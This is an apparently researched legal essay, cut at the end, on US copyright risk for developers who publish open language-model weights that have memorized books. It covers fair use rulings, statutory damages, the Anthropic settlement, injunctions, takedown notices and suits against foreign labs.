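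Leaving the books out of the training data is more reliable. For example, Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations from the copyrighted books, and these probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. Comma's developers went further and used only openly licensed text. Either choice leaves a developer with less good prose to train on, and a developer that trains on the open web will still pick up excerpts and pirated copies unless it filters those out too.

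Testing can catch some of what remains. Models memorize popular books most heavily, so a developer could start with a few thousand bestsellers, at a small fraction of the cost of testing everything. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest using their near-verbatim method during training, when a developer can still change the data. A developer who finds memorized text after training has only unattractive choices, such as retraining without the book or keeping the weights private.

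### Why removing a book afterwards is unreliable

The obvious remedy would be to delete the book from the finished model, and researchers call attempts to do this unlearning. Nobody can look up which weights hold a given chapter, so the methods adjust the model until it stops producing the text. Lemley and Cooper think removing information completely is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and that trying can damage the model's other abilities in unexpected ways. Researchers are still looking for better techniques, and *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) is one example.

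Even if a method seems to work, the developer can't easily prove that it does. A failed extraction shows only that one procedure didn't find the text, and a better procedure may find it later. Further training can also bring back text that a model had stopped producing. Cooper describes how colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the ordinary chatbot seldom produced. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can fine-tune it without asking the developer.

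Even successful unlearning would help an open developer less than a closed one, because the old file, with the book still in it, stays on every computer that downloaded it.

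## Whether fair use covers training and publication

A developer whose weights are found to contain a copy of a novel can still win by proving fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defense for AI training, and in September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia rejected it. None of the three cases decided whether publishing weights is fair use, although one concerned Llama, whose weights Meta had published.

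### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act requires judges to consider four factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copying is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in 2023, in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the Court held that the portrait's new look wasn't enough because the photographer licensed her pictures to magazines too. Lemley and Cooper think the ruling also restored the importance that commerciality had lost thirty years earlier.

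The second factor is the nature of the work. A novel, for example, gets more protection than a technical manual. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, compared with what the defendant's purpose required. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, including the effect if many others did the same thing. The first and fourth factors usually decide the case.

Judges can apply the fair use factors to each use separately, so a company that makes several copies of one book may win on some and lose on others, as Anthropic did.

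### Anthropic's two kinds of books

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from shadow libraries. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued, and Judge William Alsup ruled in the case on June 23, 2025.

Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who studies other writers to write something different. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he thought this reasonable because training requires so much text and the public never received the copies. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one.

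Alsup did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept the files as a permanent collection, including books it had decided not to train on, and he did not consider that use transformative. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them. Anthropic settled before the trial on damages.

Judge Alsup has come as close as any American judge to excusing a copy inside a model, because he found the training fair even assuming that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the books. But he said the case would be different if infringing text had reached users, and a developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters to prevent that.

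### Llama on trial

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against Kadrey and twelve other authors. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, because people read the books for entertainment or education, while Llama is a tool for jobs like editing emails and writing code. But he gave this less weight than Alsup had, because he thought the fourth factor, market harm, matters most and that Alsup had brushed it aside.

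In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's use commercial even though the company released Llama for free, because Meta expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from generative AI over the next decade. The plaintiffs challenged the copies Meta had made for training, not the copies of Llama that other people had downloaded, so he had no reason to decide whether downloading Llama distributes a book.

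His findings about output are more useful to open developers. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat long passages, and even with prompts designed to extract text, the experts couldn't get more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read them. Because this finding concerned the models themselves, a publisher of weights can rely on it more easily than on Alsup's, which concerned a service with filters.

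It may have been wrong about Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen, because Cooper and colleagues found that his *We Were Eight Years in Power* was among the exceptions. He might have had a stronger case with better extraction evidence.

The authors also claimed that Meta had cost them licensing fees, which Chhabria rejected as a legal matter. He thought a third argument could have won, that Llama might help people produce so many competing books that the authors' own sales would fall. But the authors barely raised it and offered no evidence, while Meta's expert found no effect on sales of their books after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His decision binds only those thirteen authors.

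### Meta's uploads

The ruling did not resolve a claim about how Meta obtained the books. Meta downloaded them from shadow libraries by torrent, and the authors say its computers uploaded pieces of the books to other people at the same time. Meta's engineers said they had set the software to upload as little as possible.

Chhabria judged the downloading less harshly than Alsup had. He treated it as a step toward training, so Meta's transformative purpose counted in its favor. The piracy would have mattered more if the authors had shown that Meta's downloads helped sustain the shadow libraries, but they hadn't. Two judges of the same court therefore disagree about whether a company that pirates a book to train on it has a fair use defense.

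Uploading is harder to defend as fair use, because the people who received the files presumably wanted to read the novels. Meta can reply that the uploads were a side effect of a fair use, and that scattered pieces of a file aren't much use to anyone. Cognella and the other publishers that sued later also accuse Meta of uploading, and their complaints don't depend on what Llama's weights contain.

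Of the claims in the current suits, these come closest to publication, because a developer who uploads books or publishes weights is giving copies to strangers. If a court excuses the uploads because Meta's purpose was training, open developers will cite the ruling. If it doesn't, they can still point out that people can't read a file of weights the way they can read a pirated book.

### Westlaw's headnotes

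Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, puts short summaries called headnotes above the court opinions it publishes. Its editors write the headnotes, and each one links to the passage it summarizes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions in plain English. The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how Ross built it.

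Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its system on the memos. The system returned only existing passages from about ten million public-domain court opinions.

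Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the questions in the memos. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found it beyond reasonable dispute that Ross had copied 2,243. He had earlier left fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters.

Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit argument transcript, 2026). On September 29, 2026, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for all three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled against Ross.

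On the first fair use factor, the court focused on Ross's product rather than the training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Ross stressed that its users never saw a headnote. The court answered that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a product for the same purpose. It accepted that training might make a slight difference but found the use "minimally transformative, at best".

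Ross also relied on cases that excuse copying as a step toward something else. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the game company Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit excused this because Accolade had no other way to find out. The Third Circuit thought Ross's position was different because Ross already had the court opinions and could have written its questions from those, but the headnotes were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, in the passage Brinsa quotes.

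The second factor slightly favored Ross, because headnotes are published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross said it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross had needed none of them. The fourth factor clearly weighed against Ross, because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. Its advertising had compared its prices with Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched. Ross argued that its copying served the public by widening access to the law, but this did not change the result.

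The judges limited the ruling by noting that Ross's AI wasn't generative, meaning that it created no new text, and by leaving open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would be protected. Thomson Reuters had argued that its dispute differed from other disputes over AI training, according to Hughes (2025), *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Even so, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in the pending AI suits almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the judges had done fair use a disservice.

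Ross lost even though its product never reproduced a headnote, so keeping copyrighted text out of a model's output won't always protect a generative AI company. The court also compared purposes in general terms, and a judge who did the same with a newspaper and a chatbot might find that both tell people the news. The comparison is weaker for a novel, since most people don't use Llama for the reasons they read *Sandman Slim*. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, where rights holders can sue the many AI companies incorporated there.

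### Lost fees and floods of books

Judges disagree about whether lost licensing fees and competition from new works count as market harm. They agree that lost sales count when a model reproduces a book well enough to replace it.

The fourth fair use factor considers harm to the market for a work, and rights holders can argue that AI companies harmed them by not paying for training data. But any unlicensed user could have paid, including a reviewer who quotes a novel, so if unpaid fees always counted as harm, the factor would always favor the rights holder. Courts therefore count only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop, and they don't count fees for transformative uses. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a system for licensing photocopies.

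Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Bibas took a broader view in the Ross case. Sookman (2025) quotes him as saying he had to consider potential markets as well as current ones. In Brinsa's account, the appeals court decided the market-harm factor on substitution, which is the least controversial kind of harm.

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office took the middle position that unlicensed training should weigh against companies that can realistically license the works they need. Lemley and Cooper doubt that companies can realistically license books in general. They cite the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book contributes so little to a model that negotiating a license would cost more than it's worth. Every new deal between a publisher and an AI company weakens her argument a little, at least for large catalogs.

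The dispute over "dilution" is newer. The Copyright Office observed that if thousands of AI-written romance novels come on the market, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the AI trained on, even if the new novels copy nothing protected. Chhabria adopted the idea and predicted that plaintiffs would often win with it, though he expected the damage to vary. Readers who want a famous novelist's next book won't settle for an imitation, but a little-known author of spy thrillers could lose many sales.

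Alsup had rejected the same argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a schoolchild can't write countless books in a fraction of the time an author normally needs.

Lemley and Cooper say that dilution "is not the law". They rely on a 2000 case in which the Ninth Circuit excused Connectix for copying Sony's software to develop a program that played PlayStation games on ordinary computers. Sony lost some sales, but the judges considered Connectix a legitimate competitor. Lemley and Cooper also cite Edward Lee, the law professor behind ChatGPT Is Eating the World, who found the dilution theory flawed under the Constitution.

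Connectix is an imperfect comparison because it sold one product that competed with one console, whereas a language model can compete with every thriller writer at once. The critics' stronger argument is that copyright lets a rival study a thriller and write a better one. If harm from that kind of competition counts against fair use, the law protects authors from new books in their genre as well as copies of their own.

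Dilution is also hard to prove. A plaintiff has to show that the copying caused the surge in competing works, but a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text could also write romance novels, though they might be worse. The harm caused by the copying is the difference between the two models' effects on the market, and nobody has measured that difference in a decided case.

### From a fair model to a published one

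Suppose a court finds that training a model was fair use, but that the model contains most of a novel, as Llama 3.1 70B seems to contain most of the first *Harry Potter* book. The developer then uploads the weights. To decide whether fair use also covers the uploads and downloads, the judge must first decide whether to analyze them together with the training or separately.

The developer would argue that copying books to build a tool and publishing it for people to use were one project, much as Chhabria considered Meta's downloading together with its training. The rights holder would follow Alsup and treat publication as a separate use with its own purpose, and could add that Alsup excused training partly because the copies had stayed inside the company.

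On the first factor, the developer has the stronger argument about purpose. People download a 140-gigabyte file to run a chatbot, not to read a children's book they could borrow from a library. The rights holder can answer that the memorized text adds nothing to the chatbot, so distributing it serves no new purpose. She can also cite the Copyright Office, which rated training as highly transformative if the developer deploys the model for research, or in a closed system that limits it to tasks that don't replace the originals. A company that sells access to its model can try to limit it this way, but people who download the weights can use them for anything.

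Giving a model away helps a university's fair use argument more than Meta's, because Meta expects to profit indirectly. A closed service that charges subscribers is plainly commercial. Yet free distribution isn't a defense by itself. The judges in *Napster* considered song-swapping commercial because users got for free what they would normally have bought. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that scanned books and lent the files for free, wasn't acting commercially, but still ruled against it.

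The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, doesn't depend on how a developer releases a model. It helps novelists more than publishers of case summaries, and neither Judge Alsup nor Judge Chhabria gave it much weight.

Open and closed developers differ most on the third factor. The best guide to it is the 2015 Google Books ruling. Google had scanned millions of whole books but showed users only a few short snippets of each. The judges in New York considered how much text Google had made available to the public, rather than how much it had copied. By that measure, a closed developer with working filters resembles Google, while an open developer has released whatever text the weights contain.

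The same ruling also helps open developers a little. Google had given its partner libraries complete digital copies of the books they had supplied for scanning, and the judges allowed it. But the libraries already owned the books and had promised to use the copies lawfully. A model's license can require a similar promise, but most people who download the model don't own the books it memorized.

*Ross* makes the third factor harder for careless developers, open or closed. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had needed to take as much as it did. A rights holder could argue that no model needs to contain a whole novel in retrievable form, and that the developer could have removed duplicates or tested for memorization but found it easier not to. The developer would answer that nobody can eliminate memorization entirely, as Lemley and Cooper also believe. That answer is much stronger when a model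 has memorized a scattered paragraph than when it has memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

On the fourth factor, the familiar kind of harm, sales lost to free copies, is hard to find in either case. Anyone who wants a free copy of *Harry Potter* can get one faster from a pirate site than from Llama. Judges also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, but the publisher would probably lose few sales to even a hundred open models that recite *Harry Potter*, as long as piracy is easier.

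Dilution could hurt an open developer more than a closed one. A closed provider can limit how much its customers generate, refuse to write in a living author's manner, and keep records that a court can examine. In the OpenAI case, the plaintiffs obtained an order for 20 million anonymized chat logs. Nobody has logs for an open model running on other people's computers, so neither the rights holder nor the developer can show whether people use it to flood the market. In principle the developer has to prove fair use, but Kadrey and the other plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence, so which side the missing logs hurt may depend on the judge.

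Open developers can also point to public benefits that closed services provide less of, such as academic research on the weights and private use by hospitals. The Supreme Court considered public benefits in 2021 when it ruled that Google's copying of parts of the Java programming language was fair use. But courts have been skeptical of such arguments in the AI cases. Ross's argument failed, and Chhabria called it ridiculous to suggest that rulings for authors would stop the technology.

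Many people who download weights would have a good fair use defense, such as a researcher who wants to measure memorization, but it isn't clear that the publisher can rely on it. In 1996 an appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold students packets of photocopied readings. The students might have been allowed to make the copies themselves, but the shop couldn't rely on their defense. In the Betamax case Sony benefited from its customers' fair use, but it hadn't made any of the copies. If the weights contain a novel, the publisher has made a copy, and its position is closer to the copy shop's. The comparison is weaker if the weights are free and the people who download them don't read the novel, since the shop charged for its packets and students read them.

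### Copies that never come out

Lemley and Cooper think a copy in the weights could be fair use for the same reasons as training. If the model never outputs the novel, the copy affects only how the model writes other things, and that is the transformative purpose that persuaded Alsup and Chhabria. But Lemley and Cooper think it matters that a training dataset usually stays on the developer's computers, while the model is the product, or the basis of it, because whether a use is commercial has counted for more since the Warhol ruling. They also cite Tian Chen, who defends memorization on the ground that it serves to produce text that doesn't infringe.

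The argument depends on the copied text staying in the weights without being extracted. A closed developer can try to prevent extraction, but an open developer has to rely on its users not to do it, and some of them are researchers whose job is to extract the text. Still, a judge could excuse the publisher for distributing a copy that hardly anyone reads, and hold responsible only those who extract the novel and pass it on.

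A copy that nobody can practically extract from a model may also be too trivial to infringe, which lawyers call *de minimis*. A defendant who wins on this point needs no fair use defense. Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone would make 1,000 attempts to extract a book that is available elsewhere.

That reasoning works for an open model that has weakly memorized a book, but not for Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced *Harry Potter* after a few characters of prompting. A company that kept the same model closed could argue that its filters block the book, so the same weights might infringe when Meta publishes them but not when that company runs them.

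Lemley and Cooper mention a third possibility in a footnote, that the developer may not have directly infringed because nobody decided to store that particular novel in the weights. Direct infringement normally requires a deliberate act of copying, which lawyers call volition. A court might accept this argument from a developer that didn't know the weights contained the novel, but the argument would be weak for one that tested its model, found the novel and published the weights anyway. A developer that relies on it therefore has a reason not to run the tests that would reveal memorization.

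## What courts could order, and against whom

If a court finds that a model's weights contain a novel and that fair use doesn't excuse publishing them, the novelist can ask for money, an order against further copying, and the destruction of infringing copies. The amount of money depends mostly on how many works the plaintiffs can prove were infringed, not on how many people downloaded the model. The orders are far more effective against a company that runs its own model than against one that has given it away.

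### Damages by the work

Under the Copyright Act's chapter on remedies, reprinted in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, one option for a copyright owner is to claim her actual losses plus any profit the infringer made from her work. To claim profits, she only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then show how much of it came from something else. But courts also expect her to connect that revenue to the infringement, which is hard when the company gives the model away. She has probably also lost few sales.

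Most plaintiffs would therefore choose statutory damages, which range from $750 to $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the plaintiff proves that the infringement was willful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to suspect it was infringing. Owners can generally choose statutory damages only if they registered their copyrights before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

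The table shows the totals if plaintiffs extract large parts of 50 registered novels from one model and of 5,000 from another.

| Award per work | 50 works | 5,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringer) | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $37,500 | $3.75 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $7.5 million | $750 million |

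Juries sometimes go high. The *Cox* verdict came to almost $100,000 a work before the appeals courts undid it.

The Copyright Act requires courts to waive statutory damages if a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive, or one of its employees, reasonably believed that its copying was fair use. But that rule covers infringement "by reproducing the work in copies" and doesn't mention distribution, so a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't protect a university that puts weights online.

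### Whether a million downloads cost more

For statutory damages, the wording of the Act mostly rules out Lemley and Cooper's suggestion that open release may increase a developer's exposure. The 1976 House committee report, reprinted in the notes to the US Code, says that a single infringer of a single work owes a single amount "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved in the action". A developer whose model contains 50 registered novels therefore faces the same range of statutory damages whether ten people or ten million downloaded it.

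Under the 1909 Copyright Act, courts counted copies or performances when setting awards, according to comments posted by the Association of Research Libraries (2008). In 1961 the Copyright Office proposed a single award for a whole lawsuit, but changed this to one award per work after some copyright owners objected.

Patry (2007), in *Several liability and statutory damages*, notes that this general rule has exceptions, because defendants who infringe the same work separately can each owe an award. A plaintiff might therefore seek a separate award from the publisher for each downstream infringer. Record companies tried this against the file-sharing program LimeWire, asking for an award for each user who had copied a song. Judge Kimba Wood refused in 2011, observing that the total could run into trillions of dollars. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit likewise limited the owner of a floral fabric pattern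 to one award, although several companies in the supply chain had infringed the design.

Publishing the weights may not increase a statutory award if the developer also loses over the copies it made for training, because plaintiffs get only one award per work for both infringements in the same action. If training was fair use, they can claim only for the works they can extract, which are usually a small part of the dataset. At $750 per work, the award would be about $147 million for the roughly 196,640 pirated books in The Pile, if their owners had registered them all, and $37,500 for 50 extracted novels.

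Distribution can still increase damages indirectly. A jury may award more against a company that gave a book to the public, and a company that leaves the download page up after researchers extract the book risks a finding of willfulness. The three-year limit for suing also runs separately for each infringing act, so new claims keep arising while the page stays up. Lemley and Cooper's point is stronger on whether a developer is liable at all, since Anthropic won on training partly because its copies had stayed inside the company.

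### The Anthropic settlement

Only one big AI copyright case has set a dollar amount for infringement across a whole class of authors, and it concerned pirated files rather than weights. After Judge Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library, the company faced a class action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* described the suit as covering as many as 7 million books and large enough to bankrupt the company.

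The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion in four installments over two years. It covers 482,460 works, far fewer than 7 million, largely because the class includes only books with a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti, unsuccessfully asked the court to expand the list. Statutory damages for the listed works would have ranged from about $362 million to about $72 billion. The settlement pays about $3,000 a work, four times the $750 statutory minimum.

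Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By then, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. She rejected objections that the payments were too low, partly because a verdict of many billions of dollars might not have survived an appeal. Other courts have warned that huge statutory awards to large classes may violate due process.

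According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), each claimed work should receive about $3,127 after fees, which authors normally split with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. By early September, two groups of lawyers had appealed over their fees. A class member had also appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, which could delay payment.

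Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It may keep the books it scanned. The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, storage and training, but only for the listed works and conduct up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims over what the models write and didn't license future training.

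The settlement didn't require Anthropic to delete, retrain or filter a model. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it hadn't trained any of its commercially released language models on the two collections. One class member asked for AI models to be deleted, but the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. The destruction clause doesn't mention weights, but if courts later decide that weights can be copies, authors could argue that the clause covers any unreleased research model that memorized the pirated files.

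The same terms would protect a publisher of weights less. Each download after the cutoff date would be a new distribution that the authors hadn't agreed to excuse, so the company would have to buy a license as well or take the model down.

### Orders to stop and orders to destroy

Under section 502 of the Copyright Act, a court can grant injunctions "on such terms as it may deem reasonable". A winning plaintiff isn't automatically entitled to one. She has to show that money can't repair the harm and that an order is fair to both sides and consistent with the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2006 in a patent case involving eBay, and appeals courts have extended it to copyright.

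A judge can, for example, order a closed developer to add a filter for particular books, replace the model within six months, or turn it off. Every customer uses the same servers, so the change reaches all of them at once, and the court can check the company's records to see whether it complied.

A judge could order Meta to take down its download pages and keep the memorized books out of the next Llama. But an injunction binds only the defendant, its employees and agents, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't bind a student who downloaded the weights last year.

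Meta has itself tried to use copyright to limit the spread of model weights. In early 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent. Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a tool that helped people download them, but the weights kept circulating.

Taking down a model's official page also leaves modified versions online. People shrink open models to fit on laptops, merge them with other models and fine-tune them, then publish the results under new names. Many of these versions would still contain the novel. An order would have some effect, because large companies tend to avoid unofficial copies of software, and a developer that can't distribute a model has little reason to maintain it. But since the order wouldn't recall existing copies, a judge might doubt that it would help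 the novelist enough to be justified.

An injunction would be most effective before release. But plaintiffs normally prove that a book is in the weights by extracting it, and they can't download an unreleased model. Unless the developer has to hand over the weights in an earlier lawsuit, plaintiffs usually won't have that evidence until after release.

Section 503 also lets a judge impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending and, at the end, order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". If weights are a copy of a novel, the section plainly covers them. It also covers printing plates, molds and "other articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced", so a novelist could ask a court to destroy weights that aren't copies themselves but can be used to make them. She would still have to prove an infringement, and the same reading would have let a judge order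 the destruction of video recorders, which can also be used to make copies.

Lemley and Cooper quote the *New York Times*'s request that the court destroy "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". They think there are good fairness reasons to refuse, but don't list them. The obvious one is that destroying a model over 50 novels would be disproportionate, because it would also destroy everything the model learned from millions of other texts. The strongest argument for destruction is that unlearning is too unreliable for any milder order to ensure that the novels are removed.

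The House report, in notes to the US Code (2024), explains that Congress made destruction discretionary so that a court could instead order infringing articles delivered to the plaintiff or sold. Giving a novelist a copy of Llama would accomplish nothing, but a court might let the developer keep the model and pay a continuing royalty.

An American precedent for deleting models comes from outside copyright law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission accused a photo-storage app, Everalbum, of misleading its users about face recognition, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed with their pictures. As far as anyone knew, Everalbum held the only copies. If Meta deleted all its copies of Llama 3.1, many others could still run the model because they have their own.

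### Hosts and takedown notices

A rights holder who can't recall the files can take action against the websites that offer them. The most important is Hugging Face, an American company whose site hosts most well-known open models.

A host stores a copy of each file and sends copies to people who download it. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, protects the host from damages over files its users upload, provided it doesn't know they infringe, removes them promptly once it finds out, and bans repeat infringers. The host loses this protection if it profits directly from infringement that it can control. Internet providers that only carry a download have separate, broader protection.

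The novelist sends the host a notice that identifies her book and the location of the file. The host takes the file down and tells the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the novelist sues.

Congress wrote this procedure for things like songs and photographs, which an employee can check by listening or looking. Nobody can tell whether a 140-gigabyte file of model weights contains a novel just by opening it. But the law doesn't require the host to check, and it protects a host that removes a file in good faith, so the easiest response to a plausible notice is to comply. Meta would presumably send a counter-notice for Llama, but a hobbyist might not, because a counter-notice has to include a name and address and consent to being sued in a federal court.

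Each notice applies only to the files it identifies, and hosts don't have to search for others. Somebody would have to find and report every fine-tuned or compressed version of a popular model, and a version that spreads by torrent has no host to notify. After *Cox*, hosts face less risk of contributory liability if they ignore a notice. But their own servers make the copies, so most will probably want to keep the safe harbor.

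### Fine-tuners, companies and private users

Someone who fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result has made and distributed a new file. If that file still contains the novel, the fine-tuner infringes directly, and it is no defense that Meta put the novel there. Under the House report, courts can make separate awards against infringers who aren't jointly liable, so the novelist could collect from both Meta and the fine-tuner for the same book. A fine-tuner who had never heard of memorization could ask for the $200 minimum. That request would be less convincing for Llama 3.1 70B, now that researchers have published how much of *Harry Potter* it contains.

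Fine-tuners can reduce this risk by publishing only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users combine with the original weights. The adapter wouldn't contain the novel unless the fine-tuner had trained it on the book. Each user would still need a copy of Llama.

A company that runs an open model on its own servers has copied the model by downloading it, and it also produces the text the model generates for its customers. It is in much the same position as a closed developer, except that it didn't choose the training data.

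The company can't easily pass the cost back, because open licenses disclaim all responsibility. Reed Smith counts the modified MIT license that the Chinese lab Moonshot uses for its Kimi models among them. MIT and Apache 2.0 specifically disclaim any promise that the software doesn't infringe. These disclaimers apply only between the publisher and the user, so the novelist, who never agreed to them, can still sue either one. Meta's Llama license reverses the usual promise by making the user cover Meta for claims arising from the user's own use or distribution of the model.

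Closed providers compete on legal protection for their customers. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced in 2023 that they would defend business customers against copyright claims and pay the resulting judgments. These indemnities usually depend on customers using the provider's filters, and they are useful only if the provider can pay. They also can't stop a court from ordering a customer to quit using a model. Still, a hospital or bank choosing between two similar models would have a good reason to take the one with the indemnity.

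An open publisher could sell the same protection. IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models under an Apache license, and customers who pay to use them on its platform get an indemnity. A university or a volunteer group couldn't afford to offer one.

A private user who downloads an infringing model also makes a copy, usually without knowing it. In theory, she could owe $200 for each registered novel in the model, or $10,000 for 50 novels. She may have a good fair use defense if she only uses the model to edit letters. In practice, she is protected because rights holders would have to identify her and pay lawyers to sue her. Record companies identified and sued tens of thousands of file-sharers from 2003 to 2008. One of the few who went to trial, Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The labels dropped the campaign after a great deal of bad publicity.

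So far, plaintiffs have mostly sued the companies that train models. The March 2026 chart of US cases by ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists neither Hugging Face nor anyone who only downloaded a model as a defendant. The closest cases to a suit against a deployer are those against Perplexity, a search company that has built on Llama, but they concern the articles it finds and summarizes, not what the weights contain.

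### Publishers abroad

An American judgment matters less if it can't reach the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models. The leading test is a suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. filed in Los Angeles in September 2025. The defendants are a Shanghai company and its Singapore affiliate, which operate Hailuo AI, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax.

Specialists told the studios that formally delivering the complaint in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December the judge threatened to dismiss the suit over the delay in delivering it. In April 2026 the defendants asked him to dismiss the case. MiniMax argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright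 case* (2026).

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld disagreed in May. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026), he found that he had jurisdiction over the Shanghai company and that the studios had adequately alleged both direct and secondary infringement. His opinion included an example of the output showing R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that he allowed claims over both training and output to proceed.

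The ruling is less threatening to a company that only publishes weights, because it concerned Hailuo, a service that MiniMax runs for its customers. Alibaba could argue that it released Qwen to the whole world and aimed it at nobody in particular. That argument may fail, because in 2022 the Ninth Circuit found jurisdiction over a Vietnamese company that had offered its music app through American app stores, and uploading weights to Hugging Face is fairly similar.

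American copyright law also generally does not apply abroad. If Alibaba copied a novel in Hangzhou to train Qwen, a US court normally could not rule on that copying. It could rule on copies made in the United States, including those that Americans download, so the claim over weights matters more against a foreign publisher than against Meta. An injunction under section 502 applies throughout the United States but not beyond it. Courts in other countries face similar limits, though the Munich judges ordered Suno to stop using six songs for training in America.

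Collecting the money is the hardest part. A defendant with American subsidiaries or bank accounts has assets that an American court can reach, but a small lab in Shenzhen may have none in the United States. The plaintiff would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have recognized a few American judgments since 2017, but the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance on recognizing foreign judgments does not cover intellectual property cases.

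Two shadow libraries kept running after courts ordered them to pay damages. In 2017 the publisher Elsevier won $15 million from Sci-Hub, a pirate library of scientific papers whose founder lived abroad and didn't defend the case. In 2024 textbook publishers won $30 million from Library Genesis, which was $150,000 for each of 200 works, the maximum for willful infringement. AI companies were among those downloading from the two sites.

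A novelist who wins against a foreign lab can still make its model harder to use in the US. She can send takedown notices to Hugging Face, and the lab must accept the jurisdiction of a US court if it sends a counter-notice. She can sue the American companies that run the model, which have US assets and no indemnity. Under Section 512, a judge can also order an internet provider to block a specific foreign site, though courts have seldom done so.

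## Whether legal risk changes who publishes weights

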